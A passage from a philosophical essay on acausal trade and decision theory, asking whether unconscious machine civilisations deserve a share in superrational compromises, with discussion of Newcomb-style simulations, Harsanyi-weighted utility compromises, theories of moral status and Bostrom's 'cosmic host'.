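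Neal objects that the choice of a reference class expresses an ethical judgement, if anything, and so shouldn't affect beliefs about facts. *Anthropic decision theory* also connects the reference class with the people an agent cares about, but treats the connection as useful. If the two are connected in this way, leaving the machines out of the class would express a lack of concern for them and give no evidence about whether they exist.

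Neal's own method doesn't use a reference class. A person takes into account everything she remembers, but only to conclude that somebody has these memories. This would rule out a reality containing only crystal-makers. It might not rule out one containing only zombies, because a zombie stores the same information about the same school. Whether that counts as having her memories depends on whether memory requires experience.

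### Reasons from inside a simulation

An agent who isn't sure where she is may have a causal reason to cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might simulate the player, who can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, taking one box loses her $1,000. As Cooper and colleagues explain, if the two are equally likely, taking one box is worth $499,500 more on average than taking both, so even causal decision theory recommends it.

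The same argument applies to the monarchs. Suppose the king runs one simulation of the queen and copies whatever she does in it. If she is simulated, cooperating causes the king to make 300 units of paperclips. If she is real, cooperating leaves her with 100 fewer units. With equal chances of each, her expected gain from cooperating is 150 − 50 = 100 units, so she cooperates even if she follows causal decision theory. This argument requires her to care about paperclips outside the simulation, which she does.

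If the king runs the simulation only with probability *t*, the queen faces a version of Sleeping Beauty, with one copy of her if he doesn't run it and two if he does. Under the answer that gives heads one third, the probability that she is simulated is *t*/(1 + *t*), and she cooperates if *t* is greater than one third, which is also the right threshold for choosing a policy in advance. Under the answer that gives heads one half, the probability is *t*/2, and she cooperates only if *t* is greater than one half. A theorem cited by Cooper and colleagues explains why the one-third answer matches the best advance policy. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that when all the dependence comes from exact copies, the policy that is best in advance is always acceptable to a causal agent who reasons according to the one-third answer.

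Cooper and colleagues extend the result to partners who are not exact copies, by treating a partner as if it ran several simulations and combined their answers. Their methods require the partner's behaviour to change continuously with the agent's policy, which excludes a king who cooperates only if the queen is certain to cooperate. They also prove that in some discontinuous cases, no reasonable theory about where one is makes CDT agree with the best policy.

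Consciousness matters here if the queen is conscious and treats that as evidence about whether she is simulated. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) considers the possibility that simulating experience takes a lot of computation and has no practical use, so most simulations contain only zombies. Having experiences would then be a reason to think one was in the real world. The paper adds that consciousness might instead be a general side effect of computation. Suppose the king is certain to run his simulation, and the probability that it feels anything is *c*. A conscious queen then thinks she is simulated with probability *c*/(1 + *c*), and cooperating is worthwhile only if *c* is greater than one third. Painless methods of prediction avoid hurting anyone who might be inside the simulation, but they also remove this reason for a causal agent to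 cooperate.

She would gain nothing by reasoning like this, because her unconscious simulation would also insist that it was conscious and therefore real. It would then defect, and the king would make staples.

The possibility of being simulated also changes the case in which only A or only B exists. The machines in B need to work out what people would have done. If they run one conscious simulation of each person, a person who has experiences can't conclude that she is in A. She is as likely to be in B, where her making crystals causes forests. The policy is then worth half of 3 minus half of 1, which is the original +1, and she reaches this figure without being updateless. If the machines use a proof instead, B contains no conscious version of her, so she can conclude that she is in A.

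### Can a machine wonder where it is?

Such an agreement seems to require an agent that can ask "Which of these am I?" Something without experience may not be able to ask that. By Schneider and Olum's definition, the crystal-makers are not observers, so a rule about which observer one might be doesn't apply to them.

A phone represents its own location, assigns probabilities to the possibilities and revises them, though it presumably feels nothing. When its signal is poor, its map shows a wide circle around its estimated position, and the circle shrinks as more signals arrive. A planning machine could do the same with the possibilities "this program is running in a factory" and "this program is running in someone's simulation of a factory". Cooper and colleagues define beliefs about location as probabilities over the states of a decision problem, without reference to experience.

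A defender of phenomenal intentionality would deny that the machine has a real thought about itself, but the trade seems to need only a functional equivalent of that thought, as with the machine's desires. Dai's agent doesn't even need to assign probabilities to where it is. It considers the effects of its output everywhere its program runs with its present input.

### The case against updatelessness

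Critics accept that paying Omega is the better policy to have had, but deny that this makes paying rational. Discussing Newcomb's problem, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that a player who commits herself to one box turns her future self into an automaton. The later self merely carries out a plan and no longer decides anything based on her own information and goals. If he is right, the policy's value tells us what it would have been good to instill in the woman before the toss, but not what she should choose now.

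In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also rejects the argument that agents who end up richer must have chosen rationally. On his view, Newcomb's predictor rewards people for being irrational, so irrational people leave with more. Someone who pays Omega after the coin lands tails can't even appeal to being richer, because she has $100 less than someone who refused. Similarly, in the example of the two universes, people in A are 1 unit worse off by their own standards.

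In the first reply, a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines Omega telling the woman that she would have received $10,000 if it had not predicted that she would refuse to pay. She would regret not being the kind of person who pays, and before the toss this outcome was as likely as the request for $100. A related reply is that causal and evidential agents would both rewrite themselves if they foresaw the game, so neither theory recommends continuing to follow it.

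Defenders also appeal to a symmetrical game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the woman would also have paid on the other result. People who pay always finish $9,900 ahead, while those who refuse get nothing. However, someone who updates on the coin's result could also pay in this game. If she knows that she would decide the same way after either result, she learns by paying that she would have paid on the other one. She has no such reason to pay in the original game, so paying there is harder to defend.

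It is also hard to decide which predictors to allow for. One commenter imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anybody who would have refused Omega. If the woman expects in advance to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is the better policy only when *p* is below about 0.33. Others reply that someone who has met Omega has little reason to think No-mega is watching too. But people considering whether to make crystals have met neither predictor, and for every universe that would plant forests in return for crystals, they can imagine another that would plant them only if people made none. They have some reason to expect more universes of the first kind, because machines that want crystals gain from rewarding people who make them, while only something that disliked crystals would gain from rewarding people who don't.

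The policy can also become extremely demanding. In one commenter's version, Omega would have explained how to build safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed differently, and now asks the player to murder 15 people. In another, it asks her to destroy the observable universe, because it would have filled ten regions of that size with good things if the coin had landed the other way. Some participants accepted such deals, while others replied that anyone who seemed to be offered one had more likely gone insane. In the two-universe example, if the exchange rate stayed at three to one, people in A would have to give up everything they had for a universe that doesn't exist.

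*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to make the recommendations less strange by describing them as cooperation with one's past self. The woman pays because an earlier self, who didn't know how the coin would land, would have wanted her to. This helps with Omega, but a person in A never had a past self who wondered, with no experiences to go by, whether she was conscious. *Embedded Agency* adds that the theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and real agents have to think of new possibilities as they go along.

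The crystal-makers can be updateless more easily than people can. An engineer can give a machine its policy before it receives any input, so the machine has no knowledge to set aside. A person who wants to be updateless about consciousness has to set aside her lifelong knowledge that she is conscious. She does this for the sake of forests that nobody will plant if she is right about being conscious and alone.

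## Whether unconscious civilisations get a share in the compromise

When Oesterheld's cooperators all act on one compromise utility function, they help a civilisation only if its goals have some weight in that function. Conscious civilisations may wonder why they should give any weight to the goals of machines that feel nothing.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three civilisations in separate universes each have 100 tons of matter. People want forests, a conscious species called the masons wants cathedrals, and the unconscious machines want crystals. Each civilisation cares about the total amount of its good across all universes. A ton of matter usually makes 1 unit of any good, but it makes 3 units of crystals in people's universe, 3 units of forests in the masons' and 3 units of cathedrals in the machines'.

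Each gets 100 units if they all make only what they want, and 300 if they all make what their own universes make best. People supply the machines, the machines supply the masons, and the masons supply people, so none of them receives anything directly from the one it supplies.

### Why the compromise is a weighted sum

A utility function here only describes choices. A party has one if its choices between gambles are consistent, whether or not it enjoys the results, so unconscious machines can have one too.

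To work out what form a compromise between such functions must take, Oesterheld uses a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. (Harsanyi's own proof contained an error, but others have since found correct ones.) The main assumption is that if every party likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise must rank it at least as high. The theorem says that the compromise utility function *u*\* then amounts to

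*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the parties' utility functions and the weights λ₁ to λₙ are zero or positive.

Roughly, the assumption implies that if every party is indifferent between two gambles, the compromise ranks them equally. The value it assigns to a gamble can therefore depend only on the parties' expected utilities. An even mixture of two gambles gives each party the average of its expected utilities from the two, and the compromise must likewise assign the mixture the average of the two gambles' values. It must therefore be a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect choices.

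The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Since they can be zero, people can leave the machines out without violating the theorem, and each party can even give itself all the weight.

Oesterheld argues against favouring oneself at all. If each party counted its own good double, it would refuse to do any favour that gave the recipient less than twice what the giver lost. With production rates of 1.5 instead of 3, all three parties would go back to making their own goods, and each would get 100 units rather than the 150 it could have had. He is moderately confident that every biased compromise wastes some gains in this way, but has no proof.

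He proves that if each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each universe, the compromise's utility is too. People can then do their part without knowing what the masons are doing. The condition fails for a party that wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere, because once one universe contains a proof, a second proof in another universe adds nothing.

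### Two ways to set the weights

The compromise that equal weights produce depends on the units of each utility function, so equal weights may be less fair than they seem. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change what its owner would choose. But if the machines' function counted 10 for each unit of crystals and the others counted 1 for each unit of their goods, all three parties would maximise the unweighted sum by making only crystals. If the machines' function counted 0.1 per unit instead, nobody would make any crystals.

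One remedy is to rescale every utility function so that its worst possible outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. Oesterheld objects that some parties would then do better outside the compromise. A millionaire who joined a beggar would spend half her resources on his wishes and get little back. Another agent might care almost only about a state of the world that is rarely possible, while its partner divides all outcomes into good and bad. There is nearly always some way to make an outcome that is good for the partner more likely, so the sum of the rescaled functions would nearly always favour the partner.

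He notes that when people make such comparisons for ethical purposes, they usually set the ends of the scale by a being's moral importance, or by how intensely it can experience getting or missing what it wants. On a scale of felt intensity, the machines' best and worst outcomes would both count as 0, so they would have no reason to accept a compromise on those terms.

Oesterheld prefers weights that give every party the same expected gain from the compromise. Equal weights achieve this in the example, where each party gains 200 units. Equalising gains still requires a common scale, but a mistake about the scale only changes how much each party gains, and everyone still has a reason to join.

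It is unclear whether to measure a party's gain against a world with no compromise or against one in which only that party stays out, and whether richer parties should gain more. Oesterheld would probably make gains proportional to the resources behind each set of values, since otherwise an agent whose goal was already popular would have little reason to contribute. He also finds Owen Cotton-Barratt's work promising. Cotton-Barratt showed that, under certain assumptions, the parties have equal voting power only if their utility functions have the same variance, a measure of how widely a function's values spread.

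### What exclusion does to the conscious parties

If people and the masons leave the machines out, the machines go back to making 100 units of crystals for themselves. The only useful difference left is that the masons are good at making forests. People can spend all their matter on cathedrals while the masons spend half of theirs on forests and half on cathedrals, which gives each conscious party 150 units.

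| | Forests | Cathedrals | Crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All three included | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Machines excluded | 150 | 150 | 100 |

Excluding the machines halves what people get, although the machines never make anything for people. (To reach this division with a weighted sum, a unit of cathedrals must count three times as much as a unit of forests. The masons' matter is then equally valuable in either use, so the sum alone doesn't determine how they split it. Oesterheld notices the same difficulty when three players share out cake.)

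Now suppose the machines can make only crystals. Giving all three parties the same gain would leave each with 140 units, because people and the masons would have to provide the machines' extra 40 and get nothing back. People and the masons could still have 150 each if they left the machines out, so they gain from exclusion unless it affects how others treat them.

### The sadists' game

An argument about trade doesn't depend on whether the traders' goals are morally good. It is therefore beside the point that nobody benefits when machines that feel nothing get their crystals, though people might defend the exclusion on that ground. Oesterheld's example of sadists illustrates this. If their donation game keeps its original numbers, they still do best by their own standards if they cooperate, because universal cooperation gives each of the twenty players 38 hours of torturing somebody (760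 in total), while universal defection gives each of them 5 hours (100 in total).

A sadist would be irrational, by her own standards, to adopt a decision theory that also required morally good conduct. Making crystals, which is pointless but harmless, is no worse a basis for trade than sadism.

Morality can still affect the trade through what the parties want. Somebody who hates torture loses something with every hour of torture the sadists gain, so there may be no compromise with them that she would accept. The machines' crystals, by contrast, only use up matter. Someone who values the machines' wishes for their own sake already gives crystals some value in her utility function. The compromise then counts the crystals twice, once through her function and once through the machines'.

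### Would others mirror the exclusion?

Cooperators can safely leave out agents who don't cooperate for superrational reasons, such as the moss, but Oesterheld thinks any stricter rule for exclusion is risky. Anyone who looks for rules that benefit her at the expense of other cooperators has reason to believe others are doing the same.

His donation ladder shows why. Many players stand in a line, and each can either give the next player $5 or keep $2. If nobody knows her place, each should give, because the player before her is in the same situation and will probably give too. If they know their places, the first player has nobody to receive from, so she keeps her $2. The second player foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line. Updateless players would give even if they knew their places. People who exclude the machines for being useless are somewhere in the middle of such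 a line, since more powerful civilisations may have just as little use for people.

Suppose two stronger civilisations have their own arrangement, and people would gain 40 units of forests if included in it. People gain 10 units by excluding the machines from the compromise. Excluding them is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the stronger civilisations exclude people by less than 25 percentage points.

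Cooperators can also have reason to keep a party in the compromise after learning that it can't help them. In another of Oesterheld's cases, two agents will each be able to take one portion of cake or send the other 1.2 portions. One values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other values vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Before they know which flavour there will be, both expect to gain by agreeing that all the cake should go to whoever values it more. If both flavours are equally likely, and a portion of an agent's less preferred flavour counts as 1 unit, each expects 2.2 units with the agreement and 1.5 without it. If the cake turns out to be vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing, but Oesterheld recommends keeping the agreement even then. Similarly, cooperators who had set the weights before learning that the machines could make only crystals would not drop the machines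 afterwards.

People could reply that they are excluding the machines for being unconscious, not for being useless. People are conscious, so a stronger civilisation can't exclude them under the same rule, and perhaps no one else can either.

A rule that excludes unconscious civilisations is specific, but the reason for adopting it may be general. If people chose consciousness as the test because they pass it, unconscious machines could choose a test that people fail, such as having no feelings to distort one's judgement. Conscious civilisations might also misjudge which others are conscious. They would exclude those they believed to be unconscious, and a species made of silicon might believe that nothing made of carbon can feel. By adopting the rule, people would make it more likely that such a species applied it to them.

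Excluding the machines is safer if people's decisions correlate much more strongly with those of conscious agents than with those of machines. That is possible, but only if the machines also reason differently. People could also have a sincere moral reason for the rule that machines can't share. But as Luca's case showed, a moral reason not to care about the machines for their own sake isn't a reason to refuse to trade with them.

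Nobody knows whether the effect on others is larger or smaller than a quarter. But in the version where the machines make cathedrals, people lose by excluding the machines even if nobody else adopts the same rule.

### Who counts morally

There can also be moral reasons to help a conscious being when acausal trade provides none. Oesterheld describes a woman called Alice, who follows causal decision theory and would defect even against her own copy. Superrationality gives him no reason to help her, but he still cares about her welfare, as he does about that of young children and animals.

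Whether the machines have any moral claim depends on a dispute that Joshua Shepherd surveys in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*. David DeGrazia holds that moral status requires pleasant or unpleasant experience. He imagines angels who are conscious but have no feelings, and who aim to do certain things because those things are right. He thinks they have nothing at stake, since they don't care emotionally whether they succeed. This view easily explains why experience matters, because pain feels bad to whoever has it.

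Chalmers thinks that any conscious being with a rich enough mental life matters, and that killing a Vulcan, which is conscious but has no feelings, would be monstrous. It is harder to explain why consciousness without feeling should matter this much. Andrew Lee imagines a creature whose only experience is of slight brightness, and he sees no more value in its world than in one where the creature isn't conscious. If that experience is worthless, adding experiences of sounds and shapes doesn't obviously create value. Jonathan Birch suggests that a Vulcan matters because it consciously registers whether its projects succeed. Shepherd objects that a zombie registers this too, though not consciously.

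Shepherd thinks the best defence of Chalmers's position is that consciousness puts a being in direct contact with valuable things. But philosophers who believe in such contact often limit it to things we can't doubt, which excludes most sunsets and acts of friendship. If it is enough to know about valuable things, zombies can do that too.

On the third view, consciousness isn't necessary. Shelly Kagan imagines a scientist about to dissect a small robot that feels nothing, while its mother, another robot, begs him to stop. Kagan has no doubt that the dissection would be wrong, because the robots are agents with plans for their own lives. Uriah Kriegel replies that someone would have to be seriously confused to think that this harms a collection of metal plates. He suspects that words such as "desperately" lead readers to imagine experiences that the robots in the story don't have.

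Luke Roelofs takes a middle position, that a being matters if it has conscious states that motivate it, whether or not they are pleasant. On this view, empathising with a zombie is a mistake because the zombie claims to feel things that it doesn't. Shepherd responds by imagining a zombie version of a Vulcan, which makes no such claims and asks only that others respect its plans. He finds no good reason to empathise with the Vulcan but not with its zombie version, and is very tempted to conclude that zombies have moral status.

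The crystal-makers are a harder case than his zombies, because some of his argument concerns beings who know what is valuable and pursue it, and crystals may have no value. Kagan's appeal to agency would cover these machines more easily, if having plans is enough regardless of what the plans are for.

Another argument is that some people would respect a stranger's wishes even if ignoring them would make him happier. These people already value something besides how he feels, and it isn't obvious what consciousness adds to a wish when no feeling depends on it. An opponent can answer that wishes matter only when a conscious being has them. She might gladly help an unconscious copy of a person that wanted its experiences back, but only because she values experience herself, and she would have no similar reason to help an unconscious civilisation make crystals.

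| | Reason to help from acausal trade | Moral status if pleasure or pain is required | Moral status if a rich conscious life is enough | Moral status if agency is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who follows CDT | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Vulcan who follows EDT | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unconscious machine that follows EDT | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Norms set by distant powers

People and the masons may not be the ones who decide whose goals count. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members could be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, beings who are simulating us, or gods. They might develop common norms by modelling one another's choices, even without contact. They could also influence places beyond their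 reach, if agents there cared about what the host did elsewhere and knew that the host's actions depended on their own conduct.

The definition requires preferences and power, but not consciousness. Bostrom lists several ways members might share influence over the norms, including one vote per person, civilisation, joule of energy or computing operation, and extra votes for older or more powerful members. With a vote per joule, unconscious machines would have as much say as people with the same amount of energy. With a vote per person, somebody would have to decide whether the machines are persons, and whether a machine could gain votes by copying itself. Bostrom thinks people shouldn't insist on the method that seems fairest to them if the cosmic order uses another.

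Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons to follow the host's norms. The prudential reasons concern what happens to those who comply and those who don't, so they would apply even if the host felt nothing. Some of the moral reasons would be weaker if the host were unconscious, a case he doesn't discuss. He compares humanity to a passenger in a sleeping compartment where everyone else has asked to keep the window open. If the others were zombies, Kagan would presumably leave it open, while DeGrazia might see no moral reason to. Bostrom also suggests that the host is likely to know more than we do about nearly everything, including morality. But a host that had never felt pain might lack important evidence about why pain is bad, so people would have less reason to defer to it about that.

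The argument for cosmic norms also depends on several assumptions. The host's members must be rational in a sense we would recognise, able to coordinate over vast distances, and concerned about places they don't control. Their preferences must give us reasons to act, and we, or a superintelligence we build, must be able to discover them. Civilisations with very different minds might use different decision theories, in which case their choices would hardly correlate. And if a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it, it is closer to domination than to a norm, and gives weaker parties prudential reasons to obey but few moral ones.

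If any host exists, it could plausibly be unconscious. For example, if consciousness evolved because it helps animals deal with surprises, it could fade in a civilisation that had removed most surprises from its surroundings. This is speculative, but norms against causing suffering might then survive only if some members of the civilisation, or the agents they traded with, still wanted them.

Bostrom suggests that the host may care less about what a new superintelligence wants than about whether it cooperates, which depends partly on how easily the superintelligence can be satisfied. Most people would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred. Machines that valued every extra crystal equally would be indifferent between the two. The host might therefore welcome them less than people because they would be harder to satisfy, whether or not they were conscious.

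### Who keeps the surplus

Following EDT or FDT does not in itself make the machines generous. An FDT agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem does so only to get the million, and she would take both if a coin toss had determined whether it was there. Likewise, crystal-makers that follow FDT will plant forests only if they expect more crystals as a result.

The three-party example shows how this could affect the shares. Suppose the machines spend only 34 tons on cathedrals and the other 66 on crystals. The masons then get 102 units, slightly more than they would have without any compromise. If people and the masons carry on as before, the machines get 366 units of crystals instead of 300.

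But if people and the masons reason as the machines do, they will each keep back 66 tons too, and everyone will get 168 units instead of 300. Machines that expect this have a selfish reason to spend all their matter on cathedrals. Equal gains are therefore a plausible result among similar reasoners in similar positions. If the machines could predict, however, that the others would settle for 102 units and do their full part whatever the machines did, the machines would have no reason to offer more.

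People could easily end up in that weak position. Suppose they guess that half of all machine civilisations would return a favour, and so decide to make crystals for all of them. Like CooperateBot, they would then give a civilisation no reason to plant forests, unless its choice was linked to theirs in some other way. To get a share of the surplus, people need to make their choice depend on what the machines would actually do, and they may not understand such alien minds well enough to do that.

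Competition from other civilisations also limits the machines' share. A distant civilisation that wanted more happy lives could make crystals in the hope that the machines would create such lives in return, but it would have to make up for all the crystals the machines gave up. A civilisation that already valued happy lives would need less in return, so the machines would probably get little of this trade unless they could create such lives very efficiently.
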